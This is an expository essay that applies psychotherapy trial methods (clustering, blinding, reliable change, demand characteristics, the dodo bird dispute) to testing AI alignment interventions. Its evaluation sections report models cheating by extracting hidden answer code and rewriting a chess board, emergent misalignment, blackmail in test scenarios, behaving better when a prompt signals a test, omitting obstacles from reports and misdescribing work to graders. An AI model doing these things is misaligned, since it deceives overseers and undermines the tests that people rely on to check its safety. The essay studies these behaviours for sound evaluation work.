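As the number of answers per run grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds the number of runs divided by ρ, which here is 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. Spreading the same 3,000 answers over 30 runs would make the effective sample size more than eight times as large.

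Medical researchers face the same limit when they randomize whole clinics or schools. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* calculates that with five clusters per arm and ρ above 0.079, no number of patients gives a trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. With three training runs per arm and ρ = 0.05, the smallest effect that the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting is also about half a standard deviation, or 25 percentage points on a yes-or-no score near 50%. The true minimum is larger, since three runs also give a poor estimate of how much runs vary.

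### When both arms answer the same prompts

In the calculation above, every answer was to a different prompt. Evaluators normally give all their models the same prompts. Some prompts are harder than others, so answers to the same prompt resemble each other, even from different models. This is also clustering, but it helps the comparison, because differences in difficulty cancel out when models are compared on the same prompts, as they did in the paired test of edited prompts.

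According to Kahan and Morris, researchers can safely ignore a cluster unless its members have similar outcomes and their assignments to the arms are related. Ignoring training runs makes a result look more certain than it is, because all the answers from one run belong to the same arm. Ignoring prompts has the opposite effect, because the answers to each prompt are split evenly between the arms.

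To put numbers on this, divide the variance of a single answer into a part *R* that comes from the training run, a part *P* that comes from the prompt and a remainder *E*. With *k* runs per arm and *m* answers per run, the variance of the difference between the arms is

- (2 ÷ *k*) × [*R* + (*P* + *E*) ÷ *m*] if every answer is to a different prompt
- (2 ÷ *k*) × [*R* + *E* ÷ *m*] if every run answers the same *m* prompts once

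Sharing prompts removes *P* but doesn't change *R*. Suppose *R* is 0.05, *P* is 0.45 and *E* is 0.50, and each arm has three runs. With 20 prompts, sharing them raises each arm's equivalent number of independent answers from 31 to 40. With 1,000 prompts, the number rises only from 58.9 to 59.4, because differences between prompts already had little effect and the ceiling is still 60.

The second formula assumes that the intervention helps equally on every prompt. If it helps on some and not on others, a new set of prompts could give a different result, even when the arms share prompts. Therapy trials in which every therapist gives both treatments have a similar complication. *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy* (Coyne, Constantino and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 30 such therapists and 492 depressed patients. CBT and psychodynamic therapy did about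 equally well on average, but 14 of the 30 therapists did better with one of them by at least 0.2 standard deviations. The developer can check for this by computing the difference between the arms separately for each prompt. The more those differences vary, the more the result depends on her choice of prompts. She also needs the spread of the runs' average scores to see how much the result depends on luck in training.

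### How much training runs differ

ρ = 0.05 is a figure for therapists, and models need their own. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured the variation between training runs in 150 small models. They started from 25 data recipes, each a body of training text together with the choices somebody made in filtering it. For every recipe they had three base models, which had learned to predict that text but had no safety training yet, and which differed only in their seed. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Then they measured how often each of the resulting models failed to refuse harmful requests.

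The data recipe explained 49% of the variance in this failure rate, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. The base model within a recipe explained 32% (16% to 59%), and the seed of the later safety training explained 19% (11% to 37%). The intervals are wide even with 150 models, so the ranking of the three factors is uncertain. By these estimates, about half of the variation came from chance, either in training the base model or in the later safety training.

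When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the reverse of the order given by the full set of models 23.4% of the time. A single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate of its recipe's average, about as large as the standard deviation of the recipes' own averages (3.5 points). Each model had already given about 64,000 answers, so a longer test would not have helped. Using three base models per recipe reduced the error to 1.99 points, which is 3.44 divided by the square root of 3, as expected if the base models are independent cases.

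These numbers also allow a rough estimate of ρ. A judge model (a language model that scores other models' answers) counted about half of the answers as failures, so its yes-or-no scores have a variance of about 0.25. The variance between models of one recipe is 0.0344², or about 0.0012. Dividing this by 0.25 gives a ρ of about 0.005, a tenth of the therapists' figure. At that value, 3,000 answers from three runs are equivalent to about 500 independent ones, and collecting more answers from the same runs could not raise that number above 600. This is better for the developer than the therapists' figure suggested, but she would still overcount sixfold if she treated all 3,000 answers as independent.

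All of these models had only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models may vary more or less. A developer who fine-tunes one base model five times samples only the last of the three sources of variation. She learns how much her stage of training depends on chance, but not whether the method would work as well on another base model. Petter and colleagues had a similar worry about their nine clinics. The difference between the two therapies seemed to vary by clinic, and this variation accounted for 12.5% of the variance, but with so few clinics the interval ran from 0.1% to 44.4%.

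Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, looked at that last stage. They fine-tuned two base models on two sets of harmless instructions, five times each with different seeds. Each resulting model's harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, two models whose training differed only in the seed scored 0.73 and 0.82. Some of that gap came from randomness in the answers, because testing one unchanged model five times also gave varying scores.

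The main finding held despite the variation. In every setup, fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful than the base model. The researchers also tested whether models based on Meta's Llama were more harmful when their words were sampled more randomly. On average they were, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model could have concluded the opposite.

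Researchers can spend a lot of effort explaining noise of this kind. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, were training models to reason in Greek, which is not an alignment problem but raises the same statistical one. Accuracy hardly improved, so over several weeks they built five more sets of training data. Then they retrained one configuration with nothing changed except the seed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range wider than any of the differences they had been trying to explain. They worked out how many runs per arm they would have needed:

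*n* ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × *s* ÷ *D*]²

Here *s* is the standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points in their case, and *D* is the difference to be detected. The constants correspond to a 5% false positive rate and a 90% chance of finding a real difference. They did not have the resources for the roughly 11 runs per arm needed to detect their largest difference, 6.3 points, or the roughly 40 needed to detect a difference of 3.2 points.

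### A finding that depended on the seed

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on flawed code led to broad bad behaviour, which they called emergent misalignment. This finding is a good test of whether a result survives retraining. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, where the effect replicated, and on 12 models with public weights. They fine-tuned each of the 12 on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and a judge model rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

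Only 2 of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code with both seeds. Three showed the effect with one seed only, and the other seven with neither. Llama-3.1-70B lost 0.99 points relative to the version trained on secure code with one seed (not significant) and 2.06 points with the other (highly significant). A team that had trained it only once would have reported it as either immune or susceptible, depending on the seed.

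Two seeds are too few to estimate how often each model would become misaligned, and a significant result in one run but not the other doesn't prove that the runs differ. Both models with consistent results had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to show a larger effect, so size probably explains part of the pattern. The safer conclusion is that emergent misalignment is real but much less regular than the first reports suggested.

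Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early to avoid misalignment, but the right stopping point also varied with the seed. They saved each model at intervals during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping at the right moment kept at least 90% of the coding skill. The last safe point for DeepSeek-V3.1 was step 8 of 40 on both seeds, but for Qwen3-235B it was step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other. A developer who used the stopping point from the first Qwen run would have stopped the second too late.

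### When only one large run is affordable

Developers often can't repeat large training runs. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which a single pretraining run for a model with 7 billion parameters took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours, and the largest models need far more. A developer may therefore have only one treated model and one control.

Trial statisticians strongly criticize this design. *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, a commentary on an exercise study with one group of women per treatment, calls it a fatal flaw. With only one cluster in each arm, the data cannot show how much clusters differ, so nobody can tell a treatment effect from a difference between the groups. The commentary asks that the study be relabelled as exploratory, with no causal conclusions.

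Unlike the exercise researchers, the developer can measure the variation between runs without repeating the whole training process at full scale. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pretraining, so she may be able to repeat it several times on the same base model. If even that takes too much compute, she can repeat the whole procedure on smaller models. Suppose the scores of these repeat runs have a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, and she should distrust any lead below about 11 points. In the invented results, her error-correcting model's 12-point lead over the model trained on irrelevant data would be borderline, even before allowing for the error from using only 500 test messages.

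Estimating the spread from smaller models assumes that it stays similar at full size. Estimating the effect itself from them is riskier. Someone who had run the insecure-code experiment only on models below 30 billion parameters would have seen no consistent misalignment and might have expected none in the largest models. Testing several saved versions of the one large model doesn't replace more training runs either, because they all come from the same run.

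If she can't estimate the spread, she can still report that this model corrects more errors than that one, which may be enough to decide whether to release it. She can also train a treated and a control version of each new model when the cost allows. Each pair adds an independent case on a different base model, and after several generations she would have evidence about the method that further testing of the first model could not provide.

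## Measuring change

A trial with a fair comparison and many independent cases can still mislead if its measure responds to something other than the change that matters. Patients are sometimes just being polite when they tell a therapist they feel better, and a model may behave well only when its prompt looks like a test.

### Choosing the outcome in advance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten classes of therapy outcome, including symptoms, well-being, missed days of work and the share of clients who return after a first appointment. Choosing among them is partly a value judgement. For example, someone who goes back to work while still feeling low has recovered by some measures but not others.

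Having a choice of outcomes also gives researchers a chance to fool themselves. Suppose a useless therapy has a 5% chance of seeming to work on any one outcome, and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers the figure, but it stays well above 5%. Researchers therefore name a primary outcome before they see any results, measure it with one instrument at one time, and base the trial's main claim on it. They can report the other outcomes too, but a surprising result among those is mainly a reason to run another trial.

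An evaluator of models has to choose the scoring rule, as well as the test, before seeing the results. METR (2026), an independent tester of AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before the model's release. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. An evaluator could reasonably count a cheated task as a failure or drop it from the results, but if she decides after seeing the scores, she is also choosing the conclusion.

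A loose scoring rule is a problem even when the evaluator sets it in advance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study of whether models cheat at chess. The study counted some unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but a bad move would also fit that definition. The same study found that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is much harder to mistake for poor play.

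The choice of prompts can also favour one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, includes a test made up of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse. Attacker models wrote them to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to do worse. The clinic that admits only people with high depression scores has much the same problem, since it selects cases by the result it is about to measure. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra is less likely to have simply trained on the test, but that doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

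### Self-report and blinded raters

In trials of depression treatments, patients often fill in a questionnaire such as the Beck Depression Inventory, and a clinician also interviews them and completes a form such as the Hamilton Rating Scale. The clinicians' ratings usually show a larger benefit than the patients' own. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Cuijpers and colleagues compared the two kinds of rating within 48 trials, with 2,462 participants. The effect of therapy was 0.20 standard deviations larger on the clinicians' ratings, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.30. That is a large difference, because therapy's whole advantage over usual treatment is about half a standard deviation.

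Part of the gap may be real, because the two instruments cover somewhat different symptoms. But a rater who knows which patients had the therapy may also see what she expects. Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured this bias in 2013 using trials from several fields of medicine in which blinded and unblinded assessors had rated the same outcome. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, the unblinded assessors found effects 0.23 standard deviations larger. They exaggerated the effect by an estimated 68% (confidence interval 14% to 230%).

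Raters who have taken part in the treatment have even more reason to see an improvement. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2013) reviewed behavioural treatments for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, many of which train the parents. The effect was 0.40 when they used the raters closest to the treatment, often those same parents, and 0.02 when they used raters who were probably blinded, such as teachers. Teachers see a child at school, so they could have missed a real improvement at home, but there is still good reason to doubt the figure of 0.40. Therapists who rate their own patients have also taken part in the treatment, and their professional pride is at stake too.

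The usual safeguard is an independent rater who doesn't know which arm of the trial the patient is in. Trial staff ask patients not to mention their treatment in the interview, and may afterwards ask the rater to guess the arm. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has probably failed, though when a treatment is very effective, the patient's improvement can also reveal the arm. The patient still isn't blinded, and the rater relies mostly on the patient's own account.

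### How much change counts for a patient

An effect size describes a group, and a clinician also wants to know whether the patient in front of her has changed. Jacobson and Truax (1991) proposed a test for this, the reliable change index:

reliable change index = (score after − score before) ÷ [√2 · *s* · √(1 − *r*)]

Here *s* is the standard deviation of patients' scores before treatment. The reliability *r* is the correlation between two measurements of the same people when nothing has changed, so a perfectly consistent questionnaire would have an *r* of 1. Multiplying *s* by √(1 − *r*) gives the typical random error in one score. The formula includes √2 because a change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error.

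Suppose *s* is 7.5 and *r* is 0.80. The error in one score is 7.5 × √0.20, or 3.35 points, and the error in a change is √2 times that, or 4.74. If the errors follow a bell curve, an unchanged patient's index will fall between −1.96 and 1.96 95% of the time. A change must therefore exceed 1.96 × 4.74, or about 9.3 points, to count as reliable. With a more consistent questionnaire (*r* = 0.90), 6.6 points would be enough.

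These thresholds are large compared with the average effects of therapy. A 4-point change in one patient on this scale could easily be noise, but an average difference of that size between two arms can be firmly established when each arm has hundreds of patients, because the individual errors average out.

A patient can change reliably and still be ill, so Jacobson and Truax added a second criterion, that the patient should end within the normal range. They offered three ways to set the cutoff. Suppose patients average 30 on a depression scale and healthy people average 10, with a standard deviation of 7.5 in both groups. The cutoff could be 15, which is two standard deviations better than the average patient, or 25, which is two standard deviations worse than the average healthy person. It could also be 20, where a score is equally typical of both groups. A patient who falls from 34 to 22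 has reliably improved, but counts as recovered only if the cutoff is 25. A patient who falls from 24 to 16 has crossed the cutoff of 20, but the 8-point change is too small to be reliable.

Critics have objected to both criteria. The index makes no allowance for regression to the mean, so it credits treatment with some of the improvement that patients who enter on an unusually bad day would tend to show anyway. The second criterion is harder for the most severely ill patients to meet. A patient who falls from 48 to 27 has improved by 21 points, more than either of the others, but doesn't count as recovered under any of the three cut-offs. People with lifelong conditions may never reach the normal range, however much a treatment helps them. Kazdin argued in 1999 that which side of a cut-off a score falls on may be a poor guide to the patient's daily life, and that therapy can help someone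 cope with symptoms that hardly change.

Neither criterion shows that the therapy caused the change. In a 2021 meta-analysis of depression trials, Cuijpers and colleagues used a simpler standard, a fall of at least half in the symptom score. About 41% of therapy patients met it, compared with 17% of patients in usual care. Researchers who report recovery rates need to report them for both arms.

### How much change counts for a model

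The developer whose model went from correcting 40% of users' errors to correcting 70% can ask the same two questions. For the first, a psychologist has to infer the measurement error from the questionnaire's reliability in a group, because he can't give a patient the same questionnaire ten times in an afternoon. The developer can run her 500 messages through the unchanged model ten times and see how much the score varies. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a change between two single tests has to exceed 1.96 × √2 × 1.5, or about 4.2 points, to be distinguished from noise at the 95% level.

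That figure covers only the randomness in the model's answers to those 500 messages. If she wants to draw conclusions about users' errors in general, she should write a fresh set of messages for each test, as psychologists do when they give the same people two versions of a questionnaire. At a score of 40%, chance alone would then produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the threshold would rise to about 6. Her 30-point gain is well above that, so this copy of the model has changed, but she would need repeated training runs to find out whether her method would change the next copy.

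The second question is harder because there is no healthy population of models to supply a normal range, so the developer has to set the standard based on the model's intended use. A model that leaves 30% of errors uncorrected might be good enough for a pub quiz but would be dangerous for checking drug doses.

A very low failure rate can still be too high if an attacker can try many times. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks on OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23%, which cuts successful attacks from 377 in 10,000 to 21. That is a large improvement by any test of reliable change. But if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 500 attempts would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9979⁵⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI accounts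 for repeated attempts by giving the attacker a limited number of them and counting a success for the model only if it withstands them all.

Showing that failures are rare also takes a lot of testing. If a model passes all 500 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 times, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, all representative of real use. The last condition is the hardest to meet if the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

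### Demand characteristics

In the early 1960s the psychiatrist Martin Orne gave volunteers 2,000 sheets of addition problems, took away their watches and told them to keep working until he came back. He expected them to stop when they got bored, but they were still working five and a half hours later, when he gave up. Orne concluded that people in experiments try hard to be good participants, which includes working out what the experimenter hopes to find. In a 1962 paper he called the cues they use to work this out "demand characteristics".

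Orne and Scheibe later showed how strong such cues can be without any treatment. Researchers at the time were reporting that sensory deprivation, in which people were isolated with little to see or hear, made them confused and anxious. Orne and Scheibe put volunteers in an ordinary room for four hours, with no sensory deprivation. Some first signed a release form, saw a tray of emergency drugs and learned where the panic button was. These volunteers showed more of the supposed symptoms of sensory deprivation than volunteers who were told they were the control group.

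Therapy is full of such cues, because a patient knows what the sessions are for and usually likes the person running them. Freud worried about what he called a transference cure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a performance of health by a patient who wants to please the analyst. Comparing therapy with a credible placebo therapy roughly cancels out this bias, because patients in both groups have a therapist to please. A waiting list doesn't do this, because the patients on it have no therapist.

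The equivalent problem in testing models is evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its tendency to say so. This can distort a result even if the model has no wish to please. Developers reward models for good behaviour in artificial situations during training, so a model may learn to behave well mainly in situations that look artificial.

Cues can also push a model towards bad behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues point out that in some well-known experiments, researchers wrote a story in which blackmail or sabotage was the obvious next step, and then reported that the model took it. In one blackmail scenario, the researchers had ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal. As a control, Summerfield and colleagues suggest keeping the conflict but replacing the menacing story. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert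 and also told that another is better. It might waver between the two just as a model wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down, although nobody would consider the dessert case a threat to humanity.

### The latest evidence

OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), both scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, while GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness. The one clear regression was that, in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI also reports this in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Because the instructions change the prompt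 and not the weights, the improvement may not carry over to the same models used outside Codex.

Equal scores are hard to interpret when awareness of being tested has risen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blogger's review of the system card, argues that they mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He may be right, but he assumes that awareness improves the scores, and comparing two models' averages can't confirm that. The omissions are easier to interpret, because if the models had noticed the tests and behaved better as a result, the true rate of omissions would be higher than the measured one.

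Measures of awareness that rely on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, miss anything that affects the answer without appearing in that text. Both measures in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra have this weakness. The first, verbalized metagaming, is reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The second, oversight gaming, is narrower and requires that the model also act on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to put incriminating information there. A future drop in verbalized metagaming would therefore be poor evidence that models had stopped responding to test cues.

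An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the cue and observing the behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The test was a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an added line that described the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour.

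| Share of runs in which the model cheated | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Apparent improvement | 23 points | 46 points |

If an evaluator's prompts had given the test away that plainly, she would have found twice as much improvement in the new version as she would have without the line. Evaluation awareness can therefore distort the comparison between two models, as well as their individual scores, when the newer model responds more strongly to the cue.

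peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used one environment, and few real tests announce themselves so openly. The experiment also lacked a placebo, such as an irrelevant line of the same length, although the small effect on Fable 5.1 makes it less likely that any added line would have done the same. On another task, with flaws that nobody had planted as bait, Fable 5.2 did exploit the scoring.

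### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Much of the early evidence for evaluation awareness came from a different kind of experiment. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. The researchers concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated.

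Summerfield and colleagues object that this confuses recognising a kind of text with knowing one's own situation. They note that an image classifier can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, but nobody infers that it knows whether its own computer is indoors. The objection is sound for that experiment, because a model that sorts transcripts well when asked might never use the distinction while working on a task.

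Evidence that models behave differently is more relevant, but it can mislead too. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs where it said the scenario was real and 7% of runs where it said it was in a test. These statements weren't randomly assigned, so whatever led the model towards blackmail in a given run may also have led it to treat the story as real. The added line in the Fable experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter decided which runs would include it, but it doesn't show how often a model would notice a test without being told.

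An evaluator can measure how signs of a test change a model's behaviour without deciding whether the model knows it is being tested. Orne showed that the panic button had changed his volunteers' answers without establishing what they consciously believed. If a model cheats less when its prompt contains signs of a test, then a test that contains those signs underestimates cheating. The evaluator can look for this effect by adding and removing cues, and reduce it by building tests from real work. OpenAI built such a test by simulating more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. In those simulations, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

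### Judge models as raters

Most developers can't pay people to read tens of thousands of answers, so they use a judge model instead. The first check is whether it agrees with people. In an early study, Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and human experts which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, compared with 81% among the experts themselves. But they were judging general helpfulness, and a model that agrees with people about that may not agree with them about whether an answer is deceptive.

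Raw agreement is also a flattering measure when failures are rare. Suppose people flag 50 of 1,000 answers as bad, and the judge model also flags 50, but only 25 are the same ones. The two agree on 950 answers, or 95%, although the judge missed half of the bad ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two raters who each flagged 5% of the answers at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so κ is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or 0.47. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

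The effect of a judge's errors depends on whether its error rates are the same in both arms. Say the developer's untouched model fails on 60% of messages and the trained one on 30%, and the judge catches 80% of failures but also flags 10% of good answers. It will report failure rates of 52% and 31%, an improvement of 21 points when the true one is 30. Suppose instead that the training just made the answers sound more confident, and that the judge catches only 60% of confident failures. Both models fail on 60% of messages, but the judge reports 52% for the untouched model and 40% for the trained one, so the developer would measure a 12-point improvement when there was none.

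Something like this nearly happened with Fable 5.2. When peralice skimmed the runs that the graders had marked as cheating, the model's explanations made the graders look mistaken. A closer look showed that the graders were right and the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving slightly different numbers from those in its code. A rater who relies on a model's account of its work has the same problem as one who relies on a patient's account, except that the rater can check the model's account against the code.

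Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. Zheng and colleagues found hints of this in 2023, but had too little data to be sure. Anthropic has since tested whether its Claude models give a transcript a better score when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a bias of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for that model and for Opus 4.6. The bias was larger for Sonnet 4.6 and largest for Haiku 4.5. A bias of 0.2 points is harmless if two models differ by 3 points, but could decide the result if they differ by 0.3. The test covers only the effect of the label, so a judge might still prefer its own family's style in an unlabelled answer.

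Blinding a judge model is easier than blinding a clinician, because the developer controls everything it reads. She can remove the model's name and any instructions that differ between the arms, then have the judge score each answer separately and in random order. She should use the same version of the judge throughout, since a company may update it halfway through. Style is harder to remove, and if the trained model opens every correction with the same phrase, the judge can use it to distinguish the arms. The developer can check for this by asking the judge to guess which arm each answer came from, as trial staff do with their raters.

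If the judge can guess which arm an answer came from, the developer can have another model paraphrase all the answers before scoring, though this may change their meaning. She can also add a second judge from an unrelated model family, but two judges trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The most direct check is to have people score a random sample of answers from each arm without knowing which arm they came from. Comparing their scores with the judge's, separately for each arm, would expose the false 12-point improvement. Blind scoring also keeps the developer's hopes for the method from affecting the scores, which matters as much for her as for a psychologist testing a favourite therapy.

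## Comparing rival interventions: the dodo bird dispute

Once researchers can measure improvement fairly, they can ask which of two treatments helps patients more. Psychologists have argued about this for roughly ninety years, and many think the two usually work about equally well.

### From Rosenzweig to Luborsky

In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, some wet animals run about in every direction to dry off, and a Dodo ends the race by declaring, "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes." Saul Rosenzweig, an American psychologist, opened a 1936 paper with that line. He had noticed that psychoanalysis, Christian Science and a treatment based on persuasion could all claim successes, although their explanations contradicted one another. If all three worked, he argued, the cause was probably something they shared. He had no data on whether they worked equally well. Sanders (2026) points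 out in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, a doctoral thesis on the dispute, that Rosenzweig assumed they did for the sake of argument.

In 1975, Luborsky, Singer and Luborsky applied the line to trials that had compared one therapy with another. They counted how many had found a significant winner and concluded that there was little evidence that any type of therapy was superior. But counting winners is a poor method when trials are small. Sanders cites a 1990 estimate that studies in clinical psychology miss small effects about four times out of five, so most trials would have found no significant winner even if the therapies differed slightly. In 2002, Luborsky and other colleagues instead averaged the results of 17 meta-analyses and estimated the typical difference between therapies at 0.20 standard deviations.

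### A test with random signs

*A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies* (Wampold, Mondin and colleagues, 1997) framed the claim as a testable hypothesis that the true difference between any two therapies is zero, provided both are meant to work. Wampold and colleagues searched six journals from 1970 to 1995 for trials that compared two such "bona fide" therapies directly. A therapy qualified if a therapist with at least a master's degree tailored it to the patient, and if it met two of four other conditions, such as having a manual or citing an established approach. These rules excluded placebo therapies, which are easy to outperform. Because the trials were direct comparisons, both therapies in each pair were tested on the same kind of patients with the same questionnaires.

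When a trial compares two therapies, such as exposure and relaxation, the sign of the effect size is arbitrary, because there is no standard order for subtracting one result from the other, and swapping them turns +0.3 into −0.3. Trials that compare therapy with a waiting list avoid this problem because everyone subtracts in the same order, so a positive number always favours therapy. Earlier reviewers had sorted therapies into schools and made one school the reference, but that leaves out every comparison within a school. Wampold and colleagues instead gave each effect size a plus or minus sign at random.

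Random signs make the average come out near zero whatever the truth, so the team looked at the spread. If no therapy is better than any other, the results should scatter around zero only as widely as chance allows. If some therapies are much better than others, too many results will lie far from zero on both sides. The test statistic was

*Q* = the sum, over all comparisons, of (effect size² ÷ variance of that effect size)

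With 277 comparisons, chance alone should give a *Q* of about 276. The actual *Q* was 241, so there was no sign of extra spread.

The team also averaged the absolute values of the differences, which gave 0.19, or at most 0.21 in other versions of the analysis. They called this an upper bound, because errors can't cancel out when they all count as positive. Chance alone would produce about the same average. The precision they report implies a standard error of roughly 0.27 for a typical comparison. If the true difference is zero, the average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 0.21.

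The study is strong evidence against large differences between the therapies it covered, but only weak evidence against small ones. On the same figures, true differences with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have raised *Q* to about 430, well above the threshold for significance. A standard deviation of 0.1 would have raised it only to about 315, right at the threshold. These estimates treat the comparisons as independent, although some involved the same patients.

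Wampold and colleagues tested two more predictions. Stiles, Shapiro and Elliott (1986), in *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent?*, had suggested that poor research methods might be hiding real differences between therapies. If so, later and better trials should find bigger differences. And if therapies do differ in effectiveness, the difference should be larger between dissimilar therapies than between similar ones, so six experienced psychologists rated the similarity of each pair. Neither the year of the trial nor the similarity of the therapies predicted the size of the difference. The team cautioned that behavioural and cognitive therapies dominated the trials, that many disorders hardly appeared, and that two treatments with comparable average results are not necessarily interchangeable for a given patient.

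### The case for real differences

Crits-Christoph objected in 1997 that most of the comparisons set one form of CBT against another, so ties were to be expected. He picked out 29 studies that made other comparisons and did not use students as patients. At least 14 of them had found a large, significant difference on some measure. Wampold and colleagues replied that the full set of studies contained nearly 3,000 outcome measures, and that anyone who searches so many afterwards will find counterexamples. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 150 significant differences. The 14 studies therefore don't prove that some therapies work better than others, but the reply doesn't settle whether researchers should average all the measures in a trial. If one therapy is better at stopping panic attacks, averaging panic with low mood and satisfaction with life could hide that difference.

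In 2014 Marcus and colleagues repeated the random-sign test with clinical patients only, and analysed the main symptoms separately from the secondary measures. By Sanders's account, *Q* for the main symptoms at the end of treatment was 107, compared with about 49 expected by chance. The secondary measures showed no significant extra spread. CBT was ahead of the other therapies on the main symptoms by 0.16 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.26), and by the same amount at follow-up.

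An average over all disorders can also hide the fact that one therapy works better for a particular disorder. Siev and Chambless (2007) found that cognitive therapy did better than relaxation for panic disorder, but that the two did about equally well for generalized anxiety. In reviews of treatments for post-traumatic stress, Benish and colleagues (2008) concluded that the therapies were equally effective, while Tran and Gregor (2016) found a difference between trauma-focused therapies and others.

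The strongest evidence for the dodo bird verdict comes from depression. In 2021 Cuijpers and colleagues published a network meta-analysis of 331 trials with more than 34,000 patients, covering eight types of therapy. The types did not differ significantly, except that nondirective supportive counselling did worse than all the others. Defenders of the verdict can explain even that exception, since researchers who use supportive counselling as a control may not try very hard to make it work. Sanders distrusts network meta-analysis because its indirect comparisons are valid only if the trials resemble each other in everything except the treatments.

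Defenders of the dodo bird verdict can reasonably reply to findings like those of Marcus and colleagues that the remaining differences are small and could come from researchers' allegiance to one of the therapies. Their opponents answer that small differences add up across many patients. Sanders calculates that if one therapy leads by 0.20, about one more patient will have a better outcome for every nine who get it instead of the other. In a national health programme, that would be tens of thousands of people.

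### Where the dispute stands

Sanders found 53 meta-analyses of direct comparisons published between November 1997 and June 2025. About a third supported equal effectiveness, 55% rejected it, and the rest were mixed. This majority does not establish that therapies differ in effectiveness, because counting meta-analyses has the same weakness as Luborsky's counting of trials, and many of the meta-analyses must have pooled the same trials.

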